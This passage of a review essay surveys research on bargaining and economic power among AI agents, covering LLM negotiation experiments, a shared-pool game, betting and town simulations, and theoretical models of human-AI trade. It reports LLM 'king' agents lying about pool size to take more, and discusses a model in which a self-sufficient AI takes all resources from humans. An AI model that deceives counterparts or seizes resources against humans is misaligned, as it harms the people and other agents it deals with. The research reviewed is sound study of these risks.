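A larger budget did not help buyers either, and for some principals it was a disadvantage. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the budget level where buyers paid most than at the one where they paid least, and agents with ample budgets tended to accept any price they could afford. The difference in discounts exaggerates the effect, because a buyer with a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But several models with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget.

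### Supply contracts within one developer's models

Liang and Xu studied a more complicated negotiation. A seller produces goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. When demand is high, the best quantity is 80 units. Producing them costs the seller $2,400, and they bring the buyer about $4,560 on average, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off.

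Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, sorted into flagship, mid-tier and baseline models. In the main tests, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, before subtracting the cost of delay. Flagship pairs achieved 98.9% of that surplus and baseline pairs 91.0%. Baseline pairs accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, while flagship pairs never did. More capable agents therefore created more value, but these tests cannot show whether a more capable agent takes more from a weaker one.

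For that, Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 got more than GPT-5-mini as either buyer or seller, whichever model it faced. The buyer got less when both agents were GPT-5.2 (37.9%) than when both were GPT-5-mini (41.9%), because the seller was stronger too.

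As in the simulated consumer market, the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Upgrading the buyer raised the buyer's share by 3 or 10 percentage points, depending on the seller, while upgrading the seller lowered it by 7 or 14 points. GPT-5.2 gained as a seller by holding out. Its negotiations with the other model lasted 2.46 rounds on average when it sold and 2.03 when it bought.

### Bargaining habits that differ between developers

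The pattern changed when flagship models from different developers negotiated with each other. Liang and Xu had each of three flagships negotiate with the other two, as both buyer and seller. The buyer's shares below combine these results with those for identical pairs. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from the averages they report.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
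|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller against every buyer. Liang and Xu rank Google's Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, where it averaged 67% as buyer and 48% as seller. They conclude that a developer's bargaining profile can outweigh capability.

The table suggests a different ranking for buyers. Against any given seller, Qwen3-Max obtained a larger share than Gemini-3-Pro did. Gemini's average as a buyer is high partly because half of its sellers were copies of Qwen3-Max, a weak seller that Qwen buyers met only when both sides used the same model. A principal could therefore gain by choosing Qwen3-Max as a buyer but lose by choosing it as a seller.

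Whether this counts as overriding capability depends on how one measures capability. All three models achieved at least 98% of the possible surplus when they negotiated with themselves, so the gaps are unlikely to come from differences in their ability to find efficient contracts. But "flagship" is each developer's own label, and the models may differ in other relevant skills.

The models' opening offers suggest that they have different bargaining habits. Gemini-3-Pro typically began by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to respond passively and add a small margin to its cost. Such cost-plus pricing gives the buyer most of the surplus when the goods are worth far more than they cost to make. Liang and Xu cannot tell which part of a model's training produced its habits.

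Persuasive language is not the main cause of the differences between developers' models, which persisted when Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers. This restriction produced no detectable change in the buyer's share for five of the nine models, but for pairs of GPT-5-mini agents the share rose from 42% to 51%.

### Prompted patience

The discount factors that Liang and Xu put in the prompt had the largest influence on the division in these experiments. They call an agent's discount factor its patience. With a factor of 0.9, an agreement loses 10% of its value to the agent with each round of delay. Each agent knew both factors.

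Discounting can reduce the many possible divisions to one. Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1982 for two parties who take turns making offers and know everything about each other. Each proposer offers the other party just enough to make it indifferent between accepting now and making its own proposal next round. Let x be the buyer's share when it proposes, y the seller's share when it proposes, and δB and δS their discount factors. Then

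1 − x = δS · y and 1 − y = δB · x,

which gives x = (1 − δS)/(1 − δB · δS). If the buyer's factor is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.4, a buyer that proposes first gets 94%, and one that proposes second still gets 84%. The seller has to give way because it loses most of its share by waiting.

The language models responded in the same direction, but less strongly. The theoretical figures in this table also account for the buyer's private information about demand.

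| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share between language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

Liang and Xu calculate that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the division and capability for 8%. However, all the factors they varied explain only about 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total and capability for about 1%. These figures come from negotiations between identical models, where a higher tier strengthened both sides at once, so they are weak evidence of the value of having a better agent than the other party. Patience still mattered more when GPT-5.2 was paired with GPT-5-mini, moving the division by about 40 percentage points, while capability moved it by up to 17.

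Since the principal writes the prompt, it can give its agent a factor that differs from its own real cost of delay. Liang and Xu compared the payoffs from three settings while the other agent's patience stayed at 0.9:

- If a seller's true factor was 0.9, telling the agent the truth was best on average for all nine models.
- If a seller's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more for the seller when the prompt gave 0.9.
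- If a buyer's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more for the buyer when the prompt gave a lower factor, contrary to what the simple theory suggests.

An impatient seller can thus gain by misstating its preferences to its own agent, like the principals in the section on commitment. But in the experiment, the other agent received the misstated number as a fact. A real counterpart might not believe it, and its principal could also exaggerate. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when both principals exaggerate.

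In a further test without discounting in the prompts or the payoffs, theory no longer predicted a single division, but the models' habits still influenced the outcome. The differences between developers remained in the same order, with buyers getting the most when both agents were Qwen models and the least when both came from OpenAI. Negotiations lengthened from 3.4 to 4.0 rounds.

### Why capability does not always decide

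The studies agree more than their headline conclusions suggest. The more capable model got better terms, both as buyer and as seller, in all three comparisons within one developer's range: Opus and Haiku, the six sizes of Qwen2.5, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Models from one developer are likely to share much of their training, and perhaps a similar way of making opening offers and concessions. Between developers, those habits can differ more than the models' skill does.

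The size of the capability gap may matter too. Zhu and colleagues compared models several generations apart, some of which misjudged their own limits in a noticeable share of negotiations. A competent agent can exploit such errors whatever its bargaining style. The flagship models that Liang and Xu paired almost never made these errors, so differences in how hard the agents bargained could have more effect on the outcome.

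Most tests of newer models measure something else, so they fit this account only loosely. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated business for a year and bought from suppliers that followed six set patterns of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.60, on a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50. The choice of model affected the scores about four times as much as the supplier's pattern did. But these suppliers did not use a better model to defend their margins, so the scores may not predict how two language models would bargain with each other.

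*TERMS-Bench* (2026) also used a simulated counterpart, and 12 of its 13 models captured more surplus as sellers than as buyers. Models that closed quickly tended to get less. Among sellers that made the first offer, Doubao 2.0 Pro averaged 2.1 rounds and scored 0.55 on the benchmark's surplus measure. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.4 rounds and GLM 5.1 averaged 5.0, and both scored at least 0.75. This matches GPT-5.2's advantage from holding out, although a principal who loses a lot from delay might prefer the faster agent.

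*Who Should Know What?* (2026) paired recent models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers at a loss, even though it had access to its own cost or value, and a safeguard had to block the trade. In one negotiation involving a false claim about costs, a GPT-5.1 buyer raised its offer to a Claude Sonnet 5 seller from 23.3 to 26. Newer models therefore still sometimes make the basic errors that cost older ones money. None of these three studies repeats Project Deal's random assignment of stronger and weaker models to real people.

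### First proposals

An agent has to win a customer before it can bargain over the price, and speed can matter more than skill in winning one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which assistant agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, and service agents answered for the businesses. Assistants chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 compared offers the most, but in the contractor market it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

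Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first typically gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. They warn that businesses would gain more from replying faster than from offering better or cheaper services. A small, fast model might then attract more customers than a more capable but slower one.

The test does not fully support this warning. In a companion experiment on the order of search results, the three businesses were identical. If their proposals were also equally good, a customer lost nothing when its agent accepted the first one. A stronger test would gradually increase the advantage of later proposals and record how large it must be before agents wait for them.

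There is some evidence that assistants' habit of accepting early proposals harms customers. When assistants saw 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers in the larger restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept their early proposals. Benefits fell far more with the newer models than with GPT-4o, so a more advanced agent did not protect its customer from this problem.

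A customer who takes the first proposal also has a weaker bargaining position, because a second offer would have served as an outside option, which raises a party's payoff under the Nash rule.

Moving first mattered much less once two agents were negotiating. In the supply-chain experiment, buyers averaged 54% of the surplus when they made the first proposal and 53% when the seller did. Speed therefore mainly affects which business gets the deal, while capability, habits and patience affect how the two sides divide the surplus.

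### Differences between principals

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra tested whether people's results become more alike when everyone uses the same model. People in their experimental market wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, and outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. The researchers also matched each agent with different counterparts, and found that the results depended systematically on who had written its instructions, which mattered as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more.

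Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) quotes an abstract that uses "machine fluency" to mean the ability to instruct an agent in line with one's own aims. According to the abstract, this ability varied considerably between people and was related to their individual characteristics. Two people with equally capable agents may therefore get unequal results, and a better model might not close the gap if one of them describes their aims badly.

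Project Deal found no such effect from instructions to negotiate aggressively. Claude read the interviews and judged which participants had asked for this. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell. The items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who wanted aggressive negotiation paid $0.56 more than others, but this difference was not significant either.

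These null results are weak evidence that aggressive instructions have no effect. Participants chose their own style, so aggressive sellers may have sold different items from other sellers. The p-value for buyers, 0.778, implies a margin of error of almost $4 in either direction. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as Opus did without the experiment detecting it.

The way people gave their instructions may also explain part of the disagreement. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone, which may have helped people who would have written poor instructions on their own. Participants in the study by Imas and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves. "Aggressive" is also a vague description of an instruction. The patience experiments show that a precise instruction, such as a figure for how much the agent loses by waiting, can greatly change the division.

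### Whether the losing side notices

A principal who loses money because of a weak agent could switch to a better one, but only if they notice. After the trading in Project Deal, Anthropic surveyed participants, showing them their results from all four runs but not which models had represented them. Of the 69 participants, 61 began the survey and 52 completed it.

They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction, rated on another seven-point scale, was 0.22 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

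Anthropic also asked participants to rank the four sets of purchases and sales. Among the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the result from Opus and 11 the result from Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

The fairness ratings support this better than the rankings do. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus result for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A 17 to 11 split is consistent with about 60% of people preferring the better agent's results, but it could easily arise by chance if they had no preference.

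The loss may also have been too small to notice. The average participant took part in 5.4 deals in the run that counted, so at about $2.50 a deal, a worse agent would have cost them around $14 in total, spread over items whose value to them was uncertain. Missing two deals may have mattered more, but participants had no reason to blame the agent for sales that never happened.

Outside an experiment, people would have even less evidence of how well their agent had bargained, because they would see only the deal it made. They could compare that deal with the asking price or with what they had hoped to pay, but a weak agent's deal can look good by both standards. If the folding bike had been sold only once, through Haiku, its owner would have received $38 and had no way of knowing that Opus could get $65 from the same buyer.

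## Unequal control, information and wealth among agents

Two agents that run the same model can still be in unequal positions, because one may control more of the environment, know more about it or start with more money. Researchers can separate these advantages from skill by giving every agent the same model and varying only their positions.

### Control over a shared pool

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four copies of a language model a shared pool of $120 to draw on for 12 rounds. In each round, an agent could take up to $30, in multiples of $3. The money left in the pool then doubled, up to a maximum of $120, so the agents could take a total of $60 a round without running the pool down. If they left less than $12, the pool collapsed and the game ended.

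An agent's payoff for the round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of the total that all four agents left. Taking another $3 therefore raised its payoff by 0.25 but lowered each other agent's payoff by 0.75.

Borah compared groups of equals, who chose at the same time, with groups in which one agent had more control. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the other three had taken, but had the same $30 limit as the others. A "king" also chose last and could take everything left. In a third version, the king also told the others how much was in the pool and could lie about it. Payoff equality in the table is one minus the Gini coefficient.

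| Dominant agent | Fall in equality, six models | Fall in equality, eleven models | Average rounds survived, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.5 |
| Boss | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.2 |
| King | 11.0% | 14.6% | 4.5 |
| King who can lie | 20.5% | 28.6% | 3.8 |

(Borah also gives 10.2% for the king with six models, but the scores of the individual models average out at 11.0%.)

More control increased inequality but did not always leave the dominant agent better off. The next table gives estimated payoffs over the whole game, calculated from Borah's totals and equality scores by assuming that the three other agents earned the same amount.

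| Model and dominant role | Each agent in a group of equals | Dominant agent | Each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as boss | 231 | 294 | 216 |
| GPT-4o as king | 263 | 276 | 226 |
| GPT-4o-mini as king who can lie | 258 | 32 | 5 |

The GPT-5 boss gained although its only advantage was choosing last. In most rounds it took the full $30, while the three workers took about $9 each. The total of about $57 was just under the sustainable limit of $60, so the pool lasted all 12 rounds. The outcome resembles the lopsided equilibria in the game of chicken, because only the workers held back.

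The GPT-4o-mini king took 95.5% of whatever the others had left, and the pool collapsed almost at once. Its share of the total was about 70%, compared with 25% as an equal, but its payoff fell by almost 90%. Taking so much was a mistake even for a selfish king, because if the others take nothing, a king who empties a full pool gets 40 once, while one who leaves it alone gets 30 in every round. The models seemed able to recognize this. They were right at least 92% of the time when Borah asked them directly to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that paid more over several rounds.

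OpenAI's o3 was far more restrained. As a king who could lie, it took 20.5% of what the others left, and equality fell by 4.2%. The pool still collapsed in four of the five runs. The o3 peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 57% of their decisions, compared with 34% for the king, so they were also responsible for much of the overuse.

Lying mainly changed how the pool was divided. Kings announced a false amount in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one lower than the true amount, which gave the others a reason to take less. Equality was 0.79 when kings could lie and 0.89 when they could not, but the difference in how long the pool lasted was not statistically significant.

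The experiment follows an earlier one that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people, in which kings took $18 on average. In the first round, GPT-4o kings took $17 and GPT-4o-mini kings took $73. The comparison makes the language models look more restrained than it should, because the people played only one round and so had no future income to protect by holding back.

When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, the behaviour of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed, so the role names do not explain the results. The decisive assumption is that the weaker agents could not talk to one another, punish the dominant agent or leave for another pool. Each condition had only five runs per model, and no run mixed different models.

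### Information in a betting market

An agent that knows more can gain without special control if the payout rule rewards accurate predictions. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 in a parimutuel market, the system that many racetracks use. All bets go into one pool, and those who backed the actual outcome divide the pool in proportion to their bets on it. Qian published the study's predictions and success criteria before running it.

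In each round, one of eight outcomes occurred, and each agent had a sensor that indicated which half of the outcomes contained it. The first agent's sensor was always right, the second's was wrong 10% of the time and the third's was wrong 25% of the time. Each agent then divided its entire wealth among the outcomes. After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect sensor held at least 99.9% of all wealth in each of the five runs. The second agent finished with more than the third in four runs, and the two tied at zero in the fifth.

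The payout rule makes a result like this very likely. Suppose an agent bet a fraction b of its wealth on the outcome that occurred, and all agents together bet a fraction B of their combined wealth on it. The agent's wealth is then multiplied by b/B. Since B is the same for all agents, the ratio between two agents' wealth is multiplied by the ratio between their values of b.

Suppose the first agent bets everything on the half that its sensor indicates, while the second bets 90% on the half that its own sensor indicates and 10% on the other. Both spread their bets evenly within each half. The ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, when the second sensor is right, and by a factor of 10 when it is wrong. The first agent's small advantage in accuracy therefore compounds at an average of about 38% a round, and after 40 rounds it typically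 has around 440,000 times as much wealth as the second, which is nearly all of the wealth.

Larger bets speed this up. If the second agent bet everything on its sensor's reading, one error would ruin it, and its chance of lasting 40 rounds would be 1.5%.

All-in betting also produced inequality between agents with the same information. Qian predicted that two agents with identical sensors would end up equally wealthy, but they did in only two of the four runs that could be scored. In the other two, random variation in the model's outputs led the agents to bet differently, and an agent that bet everything on a losing outcome could not recover. Wealth concentration in such a market can therefore come partly from luck.

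Two features of the market make less-informed agents especially vulnerable to losses. Agents must bet all their wealth in every round, although one that knew its sensor was poor would do better not to bet. They also see only the previous round's odds, which don't help predict the next outcome. An agent that saw the current odds could keep its wealth unchanged by betting in the same proportions as the whole market, since b would then equal B.

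Under this rule, starting with more money doesn't make an agent's bets grow faster. Even if the second agent started with ten times as much money as the first, it would typically lose its lead after about seven rounds.

### Wealth that persists without growing

Wealth might have different effects in a market where agents can also earn wages and own businesses. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated 100 language-model agents in a town modelled on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food, ran businesses and paid one another. Most runs used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and lasted two simulated weeks.

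After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking was almost the same as at the start. The rank correlation was 0.964, where 1 would mean that no agent had changed places. Only 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the distribution, compared with the 80% expected if wealth had been reshuffled at random.

These figures show that wealth persisted, but not that it helped agents gain more. The correlation would be exactly 1 if the agents had never traded. To find out whether the economy favours wealthier agents, researchers have to give some agents more money at random and see whether the gap then widens.

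In nine runs, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth, to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, 96.7% of the resulting gap remained. If wealth had helped agents earn more, the gap would have grown. The recipients spent only about 200 rupees more than the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The longer runs also count against the idea that the rich were pulling ahead:

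| Simulated weeks | Runs | Rank correlation with starting wealth | Share held by the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 58% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 54% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 51% |

The richest tenth held a smaller share in the longer runs, although the last row comes from a single run. The results also depend on the model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b, agents changed places more often, but the distribution became more unequal and median wealth fell by 23%.

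This is weak evidence that wealth gives no advantage among AI agents in general. The agents hardly spent their money, and the actions that Regmi and colleagues describe offer few ways to use money to make more. In a real market, a wealthy principal could buy a better model, run more agents or be more patient, and patience strongly affected the division in the previous section's negotiations.

In a separate test in the same town, Regmi and colleagues raised the tourist arrival rate by a factor of 12. Business revenue rose by a factor of 4.6 but total wages barely changed, so wages fell from 90% to 20% as a share of revenue. Regmi and colleagues conclude that the gains went to owners, who could set prices and pay wages.

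Agents changed a price only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions, so the division of these gains mostly followed from the starting terms, not from hard bargaining by the owners. Inequality in the agents' personal wealth did not change either, which suggests that the extra money stayed in the businesses' accounts.

### Avoiding a stronger partner

The weaker agents in the common-pool game had to share with the king. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the Bullies*, modelled what happens if agents can choose their partners instead. In their simulations, 20 agents with different ranks compete over resources. Each round, every agent visits one other agent, and each of the two either demands the resource or yields:

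- If one demands and the other yields, they get 1 and 0.4.
- If both yield, they get 0.6 each.
- If both demand, they fight. The higher-ranked agent gets f, a number between 0 and 1, and the other gets nothing.

The agents can avoid fights by following a convention, such as "the visitor demands and the host yields". But once f exceeds 0.4, the top-ranked agent does better by always demanding, because it gets more even from a fight than from yielding.

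If agents meet at random, a large advantage in fights destroys the convention. When f is about 0.7 or more, the top half of the ranking always demands and the bottom half always yields. Inequality is higher than in either version with partner choice.

In the second version, agents learn whom to visit. They stop visiting higher-ranked agents that demand at home and visit lower-ranked ones instead. The convention survives for most of the population at any value of f. Foley and colleagues found that lower-ranked agents then earned more than higher-ranked ones.

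This reversal depends on the model's rules for visits. Each agent visits once per round but can host any number of visitors, and even a host that yields gets 0.4 from each. If every agent visits those below it equally often, as happened when f was high, the lowest-ranked of 20 agents hosts about 3.5 visitors a round. It yields to all of them and gets about 1.4, plus 1 from demanding on its own visit, for a total of 2.4. The top-ranked agent hosts nobody and gets only 1, from its own visit.

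In the third version, rank depends on accumulated payoffs. Popular hosts become rich and rise in rank. They then start demanding at home, which drives away their visitors, and they fall again. Every agent spends about the same amount of time at each rank, so payoffs even out over the long run.

Partner choice works this way only if agents can leave without losing much and stronger agents cannot stop them. If agents learn whom to avoid very slowly, the cycles can outlast the simulation, and powerful agents stay powerful. A host also cannot lose more than it gains from a visit. A platform that controlled access to customers could prevent agents from avoiding it, much as the king's peasants had only one pool.

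### Trading without the stronger party

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more extreme result about avoiding strong agents. In its model, people and AI agents sell products to one another, and the total amount of money is fixed. Each agent chooses what fraction of its money to spend with each seller, including itself, and never changes these fractions. Its payoff is its long-run average benefit per round, which depends on how much each dollar buys and how many dollars it still has.

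The second part makes buying from others less attractive. Suppose agent B spends all its money on agent A's products. If A spends only on itself, it ends up holding all the money and gets a benefit of *a* per dollar. If A instead spends everything on B's products, each agent holds half the money on average, and A gets *b*/2, where *b* is the benefit per dollar from B's products. Buying from B is therefore worthwhile for A only if *b* is at least twice *a*. Cai and colleagues prove that trade can be an equilibrium only if both agents can at least double their benefit per dollar by buying from each other.

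Even then, the agents may not trade. If both can triple their benefit from 1 to 3 per dollar and start with half the money each, there are three equilibria:

| Share of its money that each agent spends on the other | Payoff to each agent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Half | 1.0 |
| All | 1.5 |

Both prefer full trade, but an agent that starts buying while the other does not will lose all its money in the long run.

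Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two less capable people. They assume that any buyer gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either person. The AI agents never buy from the people, because they get more by spending the same money on themselves. Money that a person spends on an AI agent therefore never comes back, so in equilibrium the people do not buy from the AI agents either. Each group trades only within itself, and the AI agents contribute nothing to the people.

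The weaker group is not exploited in this equilibrium, but it also misses out on everything the stronger agents could have provided. Three assumptions produce the result:

- Prices cannot adjust. If people could charge less, an AI agent might get more per dollar from them than from itself, and trade in both directions could resume.
- Spending does not depend on wealth, as Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, note about this model. A person therefore cannot buy one valuable product, such as a cure for a disease, and then stop buying before the money runs out.
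- The stronger agents cannot take the weaker group's money or interfere with its production.

### When the weaker side's fallback can shrink

Mohseni (2026) drops the last of these assumptions in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both sides. Mohseni asks whether humans would remain better off than they were before AI if AI became far more capable than they are.

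Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, and this can be worse than what it had before the two met. Suppose humans used to get 100 and would get 40 after a conflict with AI. A peaceful agreement that gives them 60 leaves them 20 better off than conflict would, but 40 worse off than they were before AI.

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, humans need only a quarter of the stock to live as well as before. Suppose that a quarter is also enough to sustain the human work on which the AI depends. Whether an AI that does not care about humans would accept this division depends on how productive it would be without them:

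- If it could produce 60% of its full output alone, it prefers to keep three quarters of the resources and work with humans at full productivity.
- If it could produce 80% alone, it would rather take everything and do without them.
- If it needed no human help at all, it would leave humans a quarter only if a conflict would cost it more than a quarter of its potential output.

These conditions show only whether both sides could accept such a division, and the two may still agree on a worse one for humans. In Mohseni's worked example, the AI's growing bargaining power pushes humans below their earlier standard of living while the AI still partly depends on them.

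An AI that cares about humans might also give them resources, which can replace the payment they would otherwise get for their help. But if the AI's goals are insatiable, each unit of resources becomes more valuable to it as its capability grows, so the weight it must place on human welfare approaches 100%. Competition can also remove such generosity, because versions of the AI that keep more for themselves spread faster unless someone reliably penalises them, for example by retiring them or taking their customers away.

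Mohseni derives the need for leverage or care within the model, but assumes that human leverage declines as AI becomes more capable. That assumption is disputable. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. Smith makes an exception for a world where it is profitable to divert energy from people's needs to more computing. Mohseni also cites Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them.

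In both Cai and colleagues' model and Mohseni's, a self-sufficient AI has little reason to buy anything from people. In Cai and colleagues' model, people keep their own money and production, so at worst they gain nothing from AI. In Mohseni's, the AI can compete for the land, energy and materials that human production depends on, so refusing to deal with it may leave people with less than they had before.

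## Agents built on different ideas of fairness

Agents that follow different bargaining solutions may fail to agree, even if they have equal power and every designer wants them to cooperate.

### The deployment game

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats the choice of agent as a game between principals. Each principal picks a learning algorithm as its agent, and all the principals deploy simultaneously. The agents then act for them indefinitely, and each principal's payoff depends on all the agents. Ideally, the agents would maximise a welfare function that all the principals accept, and no principal could gain by deploying a different agent.

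Many sets of agents can meet both conditions, so agreeing on the welfare function is not enough. Suppose two developers want their agents to earn equal averages in the repeated three-contract game. Playing contract 2 in 11 of every 18 rounds and contract 0 in the other 7 gives each agent 23.9. But the agents could play those rounds in any of 31,824 orders, and each order is an equilibrium if both follow it. If the row agent starts with its 11 rounds of contract 2 while the column agent starts with its 7 rounds of contract 0, they match in only 4 of the 18 rounds and average 8 and 0.2. If each mistook the mismatches for cheating and retaliated, they could do even worse.

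Clifton describes the same danger in training. Two teams may each train a population of agents that settles on a stable and fair pattern, but the two populations may still fail when they meet. A developer cannot detect this by testing its own agents with one another.

Agents may also start with different priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. Suppose one agent threatens another. The target loses 20 if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out, so it gives in only if it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be genuine. An agent that can bind itself to a threat makes one only if it expects the target to give in. If the threatener believes the target puts the chance at 30%, but the target actually puts it at 10%, the threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threat is carried out, which is the worst outcome for both.

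A shared prior prevents this, because both agents then know whether the target would give in. However, who gains also depends on which prior they share. With a prior of 30%, the target gives in, and with a prior of 10%, nobody threatens it, so the target has a reason to understate its belief. Clifton suggests that, at least for high-stakes encounters, principals agree in advance on how to measure whether a belief fits the data both sides have seen.

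### Training on different welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents play each other. Two of their four games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 from any coin it collects but loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour.

The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is a repeated version of the choice between concerts worth (4, 1) and (2, 2). The other is a variant of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The agents can collect a "cooperation" coin only by moving onto it together. Always collecting these coins gives the largest total but benefits one agent more. Each agent can also collect "disagreement" coins of its own colour without the other's help, so the agents can divide the gains more equally by letting the disadvantaged agent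 take some of these without retaliation.

Most of the agents followed a form of tit-for-tat. Each learned one policy that maximises a welfare function and another that minimises its partner's reward, and switched to the second when its partner seemed to defect. The welfare function was either the agents' total reward or an "inequity-averse" version that subtracts a penalty for the gap between their recent rewards.

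In the two games with an obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. The table gives scores for the Coin Game variant. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible under at least one of the welfare functions. Flexible agents accept both functions.

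| First agent | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequity-averse | Second agent flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same disagreement about fairness severely reduced cooperation in one arrangement (0.12) and did little harm in the other (0.92). This would make sense if the first agent benefits more from the cooperation coins. A utilitarian first agent would then treat the second agent's collection of disagreement coins as defection and punish it, and Stastny and colleagues observed mistaken punishment of this kind. An inequity-averse first agent would allow the second agent to take those coins, and a utilitarian second agent would not take them, so there would be nothing to punish. On this reading, different ideas of fairness cause conflict only when an agent claims more than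 its partner's standard allows.

Disagreement can arise even if no designer chooses a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents with LOLA, the opponent-shaping method described earlier. In the repeated choice between concerts, separate training runs settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate when paired.

### Flexibility and who concedes

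A flexible agent starts with one of the welfare functions it accepts. If its partner seems to be following a different one, it picks again at random instead of punishing. It still punishes behaviour it classifies as defection. In the worst pairing in the table, making the second agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first agent flexible raised it to 0.91. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only if they accepted no welfare function in common.

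If only one agent is flexible, that agent concedes. This is visible in the payoffs of the concert game but not in the scores, which count the best outcome under either standard as a success. The table below leaves out the rounds agents lose while searching for a match.

| Payoffs (first, second) | Second agent flexible | Second agent insists on (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
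| First agent insists on (4, 1) | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal gains by making its agent rigid if the other agent is flexible, but loses if the other is also rigid. The principals therefore face a game of chicken over who builds the flexible agent, much like the earlier conflict over who commits.

More sophisticated flexibility doesn't remove this problem. If an agent's partner plays its part of an equilibrium, the agent cannot get more than that equilibrium gives it, because otherwise it would have a reason to deviate. An agent that insists on (4, 1) therefore gets at most 2 from a partner that plays its part of the (2, 2) equilibrium, and the partner gets at most 1. For the pair to do better than (2, 1), at least one of them must give up its equilibrium strategy, which lets some other partner exploit it. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and exploitability,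 and they argue that it remains even if the agents can communicate.

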